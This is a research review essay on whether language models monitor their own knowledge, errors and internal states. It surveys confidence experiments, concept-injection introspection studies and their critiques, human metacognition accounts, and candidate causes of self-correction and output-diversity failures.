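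*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that questions of fact and reasoning problems need different tests, because someone can often tell at once whether they know a fact but may have to start on a problem to find out whether they can solve it. The paper also shows that training can improve sensitivity. Models trained only on trivia questions also became better at separating their right and wrong answers on school science questions, at every model size tested.

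Ackerman had a related difficulty with models that reason before answering. By the time they chose an option, they were usually nearly certain of it, even at a temperature of 1. Their entropy therefore varied little, which left little to compare with their decisions. Their low scores in the Delegate Game thus don't show that they lacked a confidence signal earlier in the process.

A model may also have a useful sense of how likely it is to be right but not act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after they reasoned about each of 100 questions. The models were generally right more often when they were more confident, especially when they reported their confidence after reasoning. A model that used this information well would reason longer about questions it was unsure of. When confident, Anthropic's models often wrote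 less, but several open models wrote more. Low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning in any model.

Similarly, in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, a Claude Sonnet model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model's, but it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose confidence distinguished them nearly as well, asked for a hint in 13.9% of cases. Answering directly is not necessarily a mistake, because a model that is nearly always right has little reason to ask for help. As in the game where models ask, tell or pass, the best choice also depends on the penalty for getting help. A better test would vary that penalty and check whether the model asks for more hints as it falls, starting with the questions the model is least sure of.

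## Tests in which a model reports its internal states

A model that hands over a question or asks for a hint gives some evidence about its confidence without describing it. Other experiments ask the model for a description and compare it with what happens in the network. Fluent descriptions can be wrong. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Several processes in its network worked on the sum at once, including one that estimated it at around 92. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described steps that the network had not taken.

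### Labels made from a model's activations

Ji-An and colleagues borrowed their method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a score based on their own brain activity and try to change it. For example, someone afraid of spiders might look at pictures of them and try to lower a fear score shown on a screen.

In the version for language models, the researchers gave a model short first-person descriptions of good and bad behaviour, such as comforting or insulting a crying baby. For each sentence, they took the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) at one layer and averaged them over the tokens. They then reduced this long list of numbers, *h*, to a single score using a fixed list of weights, *w*:

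score = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …

Sentences with scores above a cutoff got the label 1, and the rest got 0. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the cutoff was 2. A sentence with activations of 3 and 1 would score 2.6 and get the label 1. A sentence with activations of −1 and 2 would score 1.0 and get the label 0.

The model then read a series of labeled sentences, sometimes hundreds, and had to predict the label of a new one without being told what the labels meant.

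Each list of weights defines a direction in the space of possible activations. One direction came from a classifier trained to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and most of them had no obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it read more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and it did better on principal components that accounted for more of the variation. It still did significantly worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations, so Ji-An and colleagues concluded that a model can monitor only a small part of its own activity.

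The researchers also asked models to produce a given label. Models did this much better when they could write their own sentence than when they had to shift their activations while processing a sentence the researchers had picked at random.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a model's activations and asked whether it noticed. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, he calls adding such a pattern to the network "concept injection". If *h* is a layer's activations, *v* the pattern and *α* the strength, the new activations are

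*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. They began the injection just before this question and continued it throughout the reply. They counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept and then named the concept correctly.

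Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. When he injected nothing, the publicly available Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials. None of the base models he tested identified concepts more often than they raised false alarms.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. Injecting a concept did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also have claimed an injection only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, so he changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The explanation in the prompt did matter. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20%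 to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

Lindsey describes the ability as functional and highly unreliable, warns that models may invent the details of what an injection feels like, and makes no claim about consciousness. He requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, through the network rather than through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state itself. This rules out a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because it has a strong impulse to say that word, without having registered anything about its own state. Lindsey acknowledges that he doesn't directly show that models have such a representation. He argues that answering yes to the question about injected thoughts is indirect evidence for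 one, since an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a yes.

### What a report has to depend on

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed an easier standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). On their "lightweight" account, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. One of their test cases was a model estimating its own temperature setting. A high temperature makes text more erratic, so a model could correctly report a high temperature by inferring it from its own text.

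Siyuan Song and colleagues object that anyone else could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), they count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because a model's text and weights determine its activations, so an outsider with a copy of the model could obtain them all by running it.

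Estimating its own sampling temperature could sometimes meet this standard. The network never receives the temperature as an input, but it can compare the chosen tokens with its own predictions. If that comparison made its estimate more accurate than that of a different model reading the same text, the model would have some privileged access. The standard is hard to meet in practice. Another study by Song and colleagues, which Lindsey summarises, found that models were better at predicting the outputs of models similar to themselves, but had no further advantage when predicting their own.

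Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as angry, but few people would call that introspection. They therefore also require what they call second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a state that represents something about another state, for example that it is abnormal or that an answer was a guess.

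Their example of a system that fails this condition is a simple alarm. Suppose a network had a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations in some layer became unusually large. The alarm could be very reliable, and it would depend on the activations and not only on the prompt. But the network would not need to represent those activations as altered, because the large values would trigger the sentence directly.

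The alarm is a good reply to Lindsey's argument about yes-or-no questions, because it would make Claude answer yes without recognising anything. His results do rule out the simplest version, an alarm that responds only to the size of a change. Claude reported random patterns only when they were much larger than the concepts, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. An alarm that responds to unusual activity in particular directions would fit these results, and Lindsey suggests a roughly similar mechanism.

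The disagreement is partly about wording. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise defined their targets functionally, and object mainly to the stronger meaning that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. Their new experiments also raise doubts about what the models were detecting.

### Labels that the sentence gives away

Singh and colleagues tested whether Ji-An and colleagues' task required any access to activations by training simple classifiers to predict the labels from the input alone. Their only input was the average of the numbers that the network looks up for each token before any layer has processed them, which is roughly equivalent to a list of the words in a sentence without their order. For labels based on the first principal component, the classifiers were at least as accurate as the model, and results for other components were similar.

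Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the classifier that defines the moral direction. The new direction was arbitrary, but every sentence still had a definite score on it. A model that could read its own activations might have learned to predict the new labels. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a small Qwen model gave similar results.

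The first model could therefore have learned from the examples that 1 meant "moral" and then judged each new sentence by its content. Lindsey had already raised this possibility, and Ji-An and colleagues had said they were not claiming any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. But models could still have some access to their activations despite the result with shuffled labels. People can report that they are anxious but not how active an arbitrary set of their neurons is, and models might likewise have access only to states that mean something to them.

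The same problem affects a study of conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" each appeared in the activations. The models then had to predict whether each measurement fell into the low, middle or high group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true answer and 54% about the false one. Classifiers that saw only two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common a name is.

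An ideal test would use a meaningful state that the input doesn't reveal. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues created such states through training in a 2025 study that Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result. They randomly set the preferences of 100 fictional people about things like flats and holidays, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose for these people, showing the models only example choices. When the models were asked how much each feature mattered, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The same models without this training showed almost no correlation. The prompt couldn't have revealed the preferences, so this is good evidence of privileged access. But the models may have recalled facts about the preferences that were stored during training, without monitoring their choices as they made them.

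Whether models can control their activations is also in doubt. Lindsey had Claude models copy a sentence unrelated to aquariums, and found that they represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying than when told not to. He notes that this difference may be a by-product of how models prepare to write about a topic. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) repeated the test of control under stricter conditions, with four open models and three datasets, and found significant effects only in some settings.

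*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model could raise its score over a conversation. The model might work out from earlier scores which sentences do well, which requires no access to its activations. It might use its activations to choose its sentences, or it might change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. If another model writes the sentences, the first model can't be using its activations to choose them.

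### A prompt that imitates an injection

Lindsey's injections don't appear in the text, so a model can't detect them by reading the prompt. But in his test, every injection also put the network into an unusual state, and nothing else did, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have done just as well.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition. The prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with apples and had to mention them in every response, but the researchers did not change its activations. A model that detects interventions in its network should not report one in this condition. The researchers couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders have no access to those models' activations, so they used five open models.

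Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but both also reported injections when the researchers had changed only the prompt. The table shows how often the other three models reported an injection when they had to choose between an injection and nothing.

| What the researchers did | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
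| Nothing | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Injected a concept | 35.8% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Added the misleading prompt | 32.9% | 48.5% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after the misleading prompt as after a real injection, but it may not have been mistaken about its internal state. The prompt required it to mention apples in every response, and the instructions were to name a concept only if it reported an injection. Gemma could therefore have reported one just to be able to mention apples. Lindsey's variant would have removed this incentive, because it let the model talk about a concept whether or not it reported an injection.

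Singh and colleagues also ran a fairer version with a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was close to chance with one wording of the question. With another, it answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
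| Added the misleading prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported some kind of interference after 78% of the injections and 45% of the misleading prompts. When it reported interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a misleading prompt, so at best it could only weakly distinguish the two. Its failure to recognise the misleading prompt is odd, because the manipulation was in text it could read. Llama may not have understood the options, in which case its errors are weaker evidence about introspection.

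It is also unclear how far the results apply to Claude. Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best when they were made in the second of its 80 layers, while Claude detected them best when they were made about two thirds of the way through the network. A concept injected as early as the second layer passes through nearly the whole network, much as a word in the prompt would. The two models may therefore detect injections in different ways.

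Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could monitor its states without knowing what had disturbed them, just as a person can feel dizzy without knowing why. Passing the test with three options would not prove that a model has second-order representations either, because a model could also pass by using two different alarms.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with two very large open models and 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection without being able to name the concept. With garbled and irrelevant replies excluded, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the small number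 of trials without one.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. Other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

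Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model identified the concept by introspection, because injecting "bread" into the activations also makes it more likely to write about bread. The timing of the answers supports this explanation. In the settings that Lederman and Mahowald examined, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, and its correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to have produced "apple" by default unless the injection had enough time to make another word more likely.

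They also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. In layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where Qwen detected injections best, stopping early made no significant difference. Injecting the concept during the reply therefore can't explain all of the correct answers. A trace of the concept may have remained in the network's stored results for the prompt, though that doesn't mean the model recognised it as an injected thought.

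Models may detect more injections than they report. When Qwen and Llama answered no despite an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without one, but the final layers suppressed this signal. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections made the models favour "yes" less, so a general shift towards "yes" does not explain the result.

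Lederman and Mahowald regard this detection as real introspection, and compare it to an influential account of how people may sense that something has affected them and then make up a plausible explanation. Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections, but question whether the models do so by representing their own states. A mechanism that flags unusual activity would produce the same results, including the "apple" answers.

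### Whose state is it?

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova rejects the lightweight account for different reasons. She argues that introspection gives someone knowledge of their own mental states, and that a language model has no lasting subject who could have it. Different computers may handle successive parts of a conversation, and she sees no evidence of psychological continuity like a person's. This objection is weaker if introspection can be brief. Lindsey's model only has to report a disturbance that is still going on, which may not require a subject that persists from one conversation to the next.

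Zakharova also holds that a person who introspects can't be wrong about whose state it is. Someone who feels a pain may be wrong about its cause, but can't discover that the pain was a neighbour's. A model that infers its temperature from text can make this mistake, because it could draw the same inference about another model's text.

This argument doesn't apply directly to injections, which don't appear in the text, but one of Lederman and Mahowald's controls tests something similar. They injected a concept into a model and asked it whether a different model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, the model answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. At other layers it answered yes more often about itself, and the researchers used those layers in their later experiments. Even there, at one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it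 felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen answered yes more often to the original question than to these, so there is still an effect, but raw detection rates probably overstate it.

Zakharova's last objection is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so a definition based on self-monitoring includes far too much. Like the alarm example, this gives defenders of the lightweight account reason to explain what makes some monitoring introspective. How much that matters depends on the definition's purpose. Someone who wants evidence of consciousness has reason to demand more than an engineer who needs a model to report when its activations are abnormal.

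### Evidence from inside the network

More accurate reports alone can't show whether models meet the second-order condition, because an alarm and a true monitor can give identical answers. Training can make reports more accurate. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because the training may only have built an alarm.

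They argue that researchers will eventually need to examine the mechanism, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, as a first step. Macar and colleagues found that models detected a moderate share of injections with no false positives across a variety of prompts, which makes it less likely that Lindsey's result depended on his wording. Detection was strongest when the model was in its usual assistant role, and they attribute the ability largely to post-training, which fits Lindsey's poor results with base models. The role of post-training doesn't favour monitoring over an alarm, since post-training could produce either.

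Singh and colleagues suggest looking in the network for a representation of "my processing is abnormal", which should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not just to injected concepts. If a representation seems to respond to interventions, researchers should check that it still responds when an intervention leaves the activations no larger than usual, and that it doesn't respond when activations are large for some other reason.

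The rest of the network should also use the representation, for example to decide when to express doubt. Researchers could test this by injecting concepts while a model answers ordinary factual questions, without mentioning injections in the prompt. If the model handed more questions to a teammate when the injection had made its answers worse, and suppressing the suspected representation removed this effect, that would be much better evidence of monitoring than the model answering yes when asked whether it detects an injection.

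## Do these failures have one cause?

A person who misjudges both what a friend knows and what she herself knows may have one weakness or two separate ones. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people understand their own minds the same way they understand other people's. The two sides make different predictions about which abilities should fail together, and similar predictions can help distinguish between explanations of the failures in language models.

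### One faculty or two in people

In *How we know our own minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people find out what they believe, want or intend by applying their theory of mind to themselves. He accepts that they are directly aware of what they see and of mental images, but thinks they have to infer their beliefs and other attitudes. They do this so quickly and unconsciously that the result feels like direct knowledge. Suppose a woman glances at the clock, feels her stomach tighten and hears "I'll never make that train" in her head. On this account, she infers from these clues that she believes she is late, much as a friend might infer it from her face. Part of Carruthers's evidence is that people often give confident but false accounts of their own attitudes.

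In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich defend a separate "Monitoring Mechanism" that requires no theory of how minds work. They picture a person's beliefs as sentences in a "Belief Box". If the box contains "The shop is closed", the mechanism copies the sentence, puts "I believe that" in front of it and returns the result to the box.

The mechanism Nichols and Stich propose only detects mental states. People still need theory of mind to reason about the causes and effects of those states. Nichols and Stich use this distinction to explain a 1966 experiment in which researchers gave participants a placebo and told them it would cause palpitations. The participants tolerated stronger electric shocks, but most denied that the information about the drug had made any difference. On Nichols and Stich's account, they were wrong about what had caused their behaviour, not about what they were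 thinking or feeling.

Nichols and Stich also object that someone sitting still has almost no behaviour to interpret, yet can often say how she solved a problem. In one study, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through part of the alphabet, and the more letters they remembered going through, the longer they had taken to answer. This is good evidence that such reports can be accurate, but weaker evidence against Carruthers, because silently reciting letters is a kind of inner speech, and he holds that people can be aware of inner speech directly.

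The accounts differ more clearly about what happens when one ability is impaired. The table includes a third account, in which people know their own minds first and understand others by imagining being in their place.

| Account | Can people know their own minds but misread others? | Can people understand others but not know their own minds? |
|---|---|---|
| One faculty for both | No | No |
| Separate mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
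| Self-knowledge comes first | Yes | No |

*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, tested these predictions. In the first experiment, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents made simple visual choices, such as which of two blue patches was lighter. They then judged how confident they were in one task, and placed a high or low bet on their answer in another. The autistic group, which also had more trouble with theory of mind, made less accurate confidence judgements but bet about as well as the other group.

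In the second experiment, adults without autism did the same tasks while doing another that required theory of mind. Their confidence judgements became less accurate, but their bets did not. The review *The future of metacognition research* points out that a similarly demanding task that did not involve other minds had no such effect, so distraction alone doesn't explain the result.

Nicholson and colleagues argue that people can bet well without metacognition. An easy choice feels pleasant, and people in a good mood take more risks, so they may bet high after easy choices without representing their own certainty. Language models that hand difficult questions to a teammate may also do so without representing their own certainty.

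Other human studies give less support to a single faculty. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that autistic adults judged their own accuracy as well as matched adults did, but took longer. They may have learned another way of doing the task. Nichols and Stich also suggest that some people with schizophrenia show the opposite pattern, with intact theory of mind but impaired self-monitoring. However, *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* reports that patients' confidence ratings were about as informative as other people's, after adjusting for task performance. The estimates were imprecise, and confidence about a picture or a memory may not depend on the mechanism Nichols and Stich describe.

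On balance, the studies suggest that people use some of the same resources to judge their own minds and others', at least when they make explicit judgements. Language models may not work the same way, but researchers can test them by changing one ability and checking whether another changes with it. Kim, Street and Rocca (2026) did this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* by disabling the effects of safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious or to have emotions. They found that a model's tendency to attribute a mind to itself could change separately from its theory of mind, and comparisons of the networks' internal representations supported this. But claiming to have a mind is different from monitoring one's own knowledge or output, so the result doesn't show whether such monitoring is also separate from theory of mind.

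### Training without consequences

One possible common cause is that a model's predictions during pretraining never affect the text it is given next. Suppose a training text contains "17 times 6 is 102", and after "is" the model gives "112" a probability of 0.3. Training lowers that probability a little, but the next input is "102" regardless, so the model never has to continue a text in which it has just written "112".

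G. and Lindsey use this feature of pretraining to explain why a base model would not learn to recognise its own writing, but it might explain other failures too. When a model generates text, each slip takes it further from the text it learned from. If every token has an independent 1% chance of being a slip, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one. A model with no practice at recovering might leave the slip uncorrected or start to repeat itself. It should be better at correcting users than at correcting itself, because people often correct one another in its training text.

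If this is right, training a model on its own output should help. Reinforcement learning does that, and reasoning models, which usually go through a lot of it, have little or no blind spot for errors in their own replies.

### Leaks between speakers

Another possibility is that models confuse what different people know because a text predictor can use everything on the page. Suppose that in a story, Alice says she is going to bake a cake and goes to the kitchen. Bob suddenly feels guilty about the omelette he had that morning. Alice opens the fridge. Someone who keeps track of the characters' minds needs to represent that Alice thinks there are eggs, that Bob thinks there aren't enough, and that Bob is right.

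In real life, Alice's reaction would depend on what she expected and what she found, not on Bob's private thought about the omelette. For a text predictor, though, that thought is a very good clue to what Alice will say. Writers leave out most irrelevant details, so the omelette is probably in the story because the eggs have run out. A model can use this convention to predict Alice's surprise without representing anyone's beliefs. But if it links Bob's thought directly to Alice's words, it may also make her complain about the omelette, which she doesn't know about.

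Post-training could make such leaks worse. If the demonstrations include only assistants who succeed without false starts, a model may learn to assume whatever would make a task go smoothly, for example that a file it needs exists. If developers reward an answer whenever the network contains the relevant information, the model may learn that the character it is writing knows all the information in the network. Developers partly counteract this by training models to say "I don't know".

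The cake story is a thought experiment, but GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it judged Mary as if she had known about the mouldy chips. A direct test would compare a version in which Bob only thinks about the omelette with one in which he tells Alice about it. If information leaks between characters, the model should often have Alice blame Bob in both versions.

### Too little room in one forward pass

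Models may also fail because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Suppose B sees an apple go into a bag and then leaves. D swaps the apple for a stapler and later swaps it back. Whether B is right after each swap depends on the earlier events, and the network may not have enough layers to work out the final state in a form it can use. A reasoning trace lets the model write down each step, such as "B still thinks it is the apple".

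Ackerman suggests an explanation of this kind for the failures in his game: models have trouble tracking who knows what in a format they can reason with. His results fit this, since models did better when he listed who knew what and worse on some tasks when beliefs changed more often. In models with a trace, scores on Self Knowledge were also much less clearly distinct from scores on the other tasks. Ackerman does not claim that models without a trace cannot represent their own knowledge.

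A general shortage of room for tracking doesn't fit all of his results, though. The more capable models were right 99.7% of the time when they had to say immediately what B wrongly believed was in a container. Recognising their own ignorance should take less tracking, because they only had to register that their player had left while others stayed.

### Missing habits of checking

A model might have the ability and the room to check its work but not do so at the right time. Good problem solvers stop now and then to ask whether an approach is working, or check a result before they rely on it. With practice these habits become automatic, so people hardly notice them and rarely write them down. Every sentence a model trains on shows grammar, and many passages show reasoning, but far fewer show people managing their own reasoning. Models may therefore find that skill harder to learn.

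Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared people thinking aloud with the reasoning traces of 18 models working on the same problems. People spent more time thinking about how to approach a problem. The models could do this too but often didn't, and they kept rechecking claims they had already verified. When the researchers prompted models to use the kinds of thinking that had helped most on a type of problem, the prompts backfired almost as often as they helped. People leave out much of what they think when they talk, so a transcript of someone thinking aloud is not quite equivalent to a reasoning trace.

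Missing habits would explain why a model can fail to act on a sign within its own network that its answer is wrong. But training models to reason at length doesn't reliably teach them the right habits. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were often worse than other models at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Some expressed doubt in the reasoning trace and then gave a confident answer. Liu and colleagues describe another study in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors when they reflected on them. A useful habit of checking must therefore include judging whether a doubt is justified before acting on it or dropping it.

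### Several separate causes

The failures may also have little in common. Narrow demonstrations and raters' preference for familiar text can make a model's answers more alike. Copying earlier text can keep a model repeating itself, and a model trained on demonstrations with few corrections may leave its own errors uncorrected. None of these causes requires a general failure of self-monitoring.

G. and Lindsey cite clipping as another cause of lost variety. Common reinforcement learning methods use it to limit how much one update can change a token's probability. Park and colleagues (2025) found that clipping reduced entropy even when the rewards were random, so a model's output can become less varied even when the rewards give it nothing to learn.

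The explanation that each failure has its own cause is hard to refute because it can fit almost any result. But it implies that a change that reduces one failure may leave another unchanged or make it worse, and there is some evidence of this. Training on reasoning traces reduced the blind spot in a small Llama model, but open reasoning models get stuck repeating sentences of reasoning more often than other models do. Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their variety at the same stage that they learned to write reasoning traces.

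### Comparing the explanations

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for five of the main findings. "Partly" means the explanation fits only with an extra assumption or covers only some of the evidence.

| Finding | Training without consequences | Leaks between speakers | Too little room | Missing habits | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trace, the newest models track a teammate's beliefs but not their own ignorance | Partly | Conflicts | Partly | Partly | Fits |
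| Reasoning traces help with both beliefs and errors | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fits | No prediction |
| "Wait" helps models correct errors in their own replies | Conflicts | No prediction | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| Variety falls during post-training | Conflicts | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Fits |
| Llama's entropy and its stated verdict on a prefill depend on different routes | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Partly | Fits |

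The chat version of GPT-5.2 tracked a teammate's beliefs almost perfectly. If information leaked freely between speakers, it should have overestimated what the teammate knew as well as what it knew itself. The stories that tested a model's own ignorance also left out anything that happened while its player was outside, so there was nothing to leak. Leaks don't explain the self-correction blind spot either, because a model that mixed up speakers should treat an error in its own reply much like the same error in a user's message.

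Missing habits only partly explain the gap in self-knowledge. When Ackerman asked models whether they knew for certain what a container held, the question itself was a cue to check, but the more capable models still usually said yes when the correct answer was no. But the models had to answer in one word, so they could not check in writing first.

The effect of "Wait" suggests that training without consequences isn't the full explanation, because one word can't supply experience that a model lacks. Llama 3.1 8B also became better at correcting its own replies after training on corrections it hadn't written, so practice with its own output wasn't necessary. The effect of "Wait" fits missing habits best, since the word prompts a model to do something it can already do. The word also leads the model to write more, which gives it more forward passes, but the model could have continued without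 it.

Training without consequences explains the loss of variety even less well. A base model has never trained on its own output, yet it gives the most varied answers. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which did learn from their own output, kept nearly all of that variety. A lack of room doesn't explain the loss either, because post-training doesn't remove layers. Leaks and missing habits concern how a model uses the text it is reading, so they don't explain why ten people get lighthouse stories in ten separate conversations.

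The separate routes in Llama resemble the difference that Nicholson and colleagues found between bets and confidence judgements. In both cases, something can affect behaviour without being the basis of an explicit report. This is only an analogy, and one monitoring system could in principle have two outputs. But the analogy gives no reason to expect that improving a model's reports about its text would also change how it continues that text.

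Separate causes fit the findings best, although they don't predict that reasoning traces would help with so many different problems. Some causes probably contribute to several failures. For example, a lack of room and missing habits could both lead to mistakes about beliefs and to uncorrected errors, but neither explains why separate replies become alike.

Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes much more directly than others.

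| Proposed link | Status |
|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning helps models track beliefs | Measured by running the same models with and without reasoning |
| Training on corrections reduces the blind spot | Measured by training one small model |
| Llama's representation of surprise affects its entropy | Measured by changing the representation in one model |
| Narrow demonstrations reduce variety | Partly measured, since other features of the training also changed |
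| Lack of experience with its own output makes a model miss its errors | Conjecture |
| Information leaks from one character to another | Conjecture, though some wrong answers fit it |
| Models lack habits of checking because people rarely write them down | Conjecture |

### More recognition, less variety

Models' recognition of their own text provides the strongest evidence against a single failure of self-monitoring. If a model's answers became more alike because it had stopped registering its own output, it should recognise its own text less as its variety falls. Two studies of Olmo 3, taken together, found the opposite. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of its answers, and G. and Lindsey tested recognition by measuring whether its entropy was lower on its own text.

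| After this stage | Variety left in the 7-billion-parameter Think model | Lower entropy on own text in the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | No clear effect |
| Demonstrations | 38% | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Preference pairs | 34% | In all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | In all three formats, by a wider margin |

The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and may have had different training data, but it suggests that the two measures don't simply capture the same effect. Variety hardly changed after the first stage of post-training, while the entropy effect spread to more formats and then grew.

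Part of the connection may come from measuring recognition by entropy, since a confident model tends to write text that keeps its entropy low. But the effect is a difference between a model's own text and other models' text, so a model equally confident about all text would not show it.

G. and Lindsey suggest why recognition and low entropy might occur together. A model writing its own reply may benefit from being less random, because each random choice of token can lead it away from what it was going to write. When it reads someone else's text, it has to allow for choices it would not have made.

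Lack of variety may also make a model's text easier to recognise. A reader who knew how the Ministral models tend to open a poem, for example, could sometimes identify them from the first line. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with rewards that preserve variety, and asking each copy to pick out its own writing. If the more varied copy did worse, the loss of variety would be helping recognition.

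The failures could still have a single cause if self-monitoring includes how a model reacts to its own text as well as whether it registers that text. Post-training may teach a model to treat whatever appears in its own turn as reliable, which could lower its entropy and make it less likely to correct errors and more likely to continue a loop. This is a more plausible common cause than a failure to register its own text, but it is a conjecture and would not explain why replies in separate conversations are so similar.

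Two other results count against the idea that recognition leads to too much trust. Base models got stuck repeating digits about as often as post-trained models, although the base models that G. and Lindsey tested showed no clear sign of recognising their own text. In Olmo 3, the entropy effect was largest after reinforcement learning. If the idea were right, one would expect reasoning models to correct fewer of their own errors, but they have little or no blind spot. The evidence comes from different models, however, so it doesn't rule the idea out.

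The two methods for changing a network's internal states could provide a better test. Tsui made a small Llama model correct more of the errors in its own replies by shifting its state towards the state it had after a user's error. If misplaced trust causes the blind spot, the same shift should also raise the model's entropy, and increasing its internal representation of surprise, as G. and Lindsey did in a larger Llama model, should make it correct more of its own errors.

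## What self-monitoring has to do with agency

A model that trusts its own text too much may still complete many tasks. Whether it counts as an agent depends on how we define "agent", and people who disagree about agency in language models often have different abilities in mind.

| What "agency" may mean | Example | Self-monitoring it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing outputs for their effects | Asking which operating system a user has because the answer will rule out half the faults | None beyond reading the present situation |
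| Treating outputs as one's own actions | Recognising that a file is missing because one deleted it | Telling what one did from what others did |
| Regulating oneself | Asking, deferring or stopping when one's knowledge or authority runs out | Monitoring one's knowledge and progress, and acting on the result |

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A chess program picks each move for its effect on the game, but it needs only the position on the board. It would play the same move if someone else had made all the earlier ones. It also doesn't ask for help with a type of endgame it plays badly.

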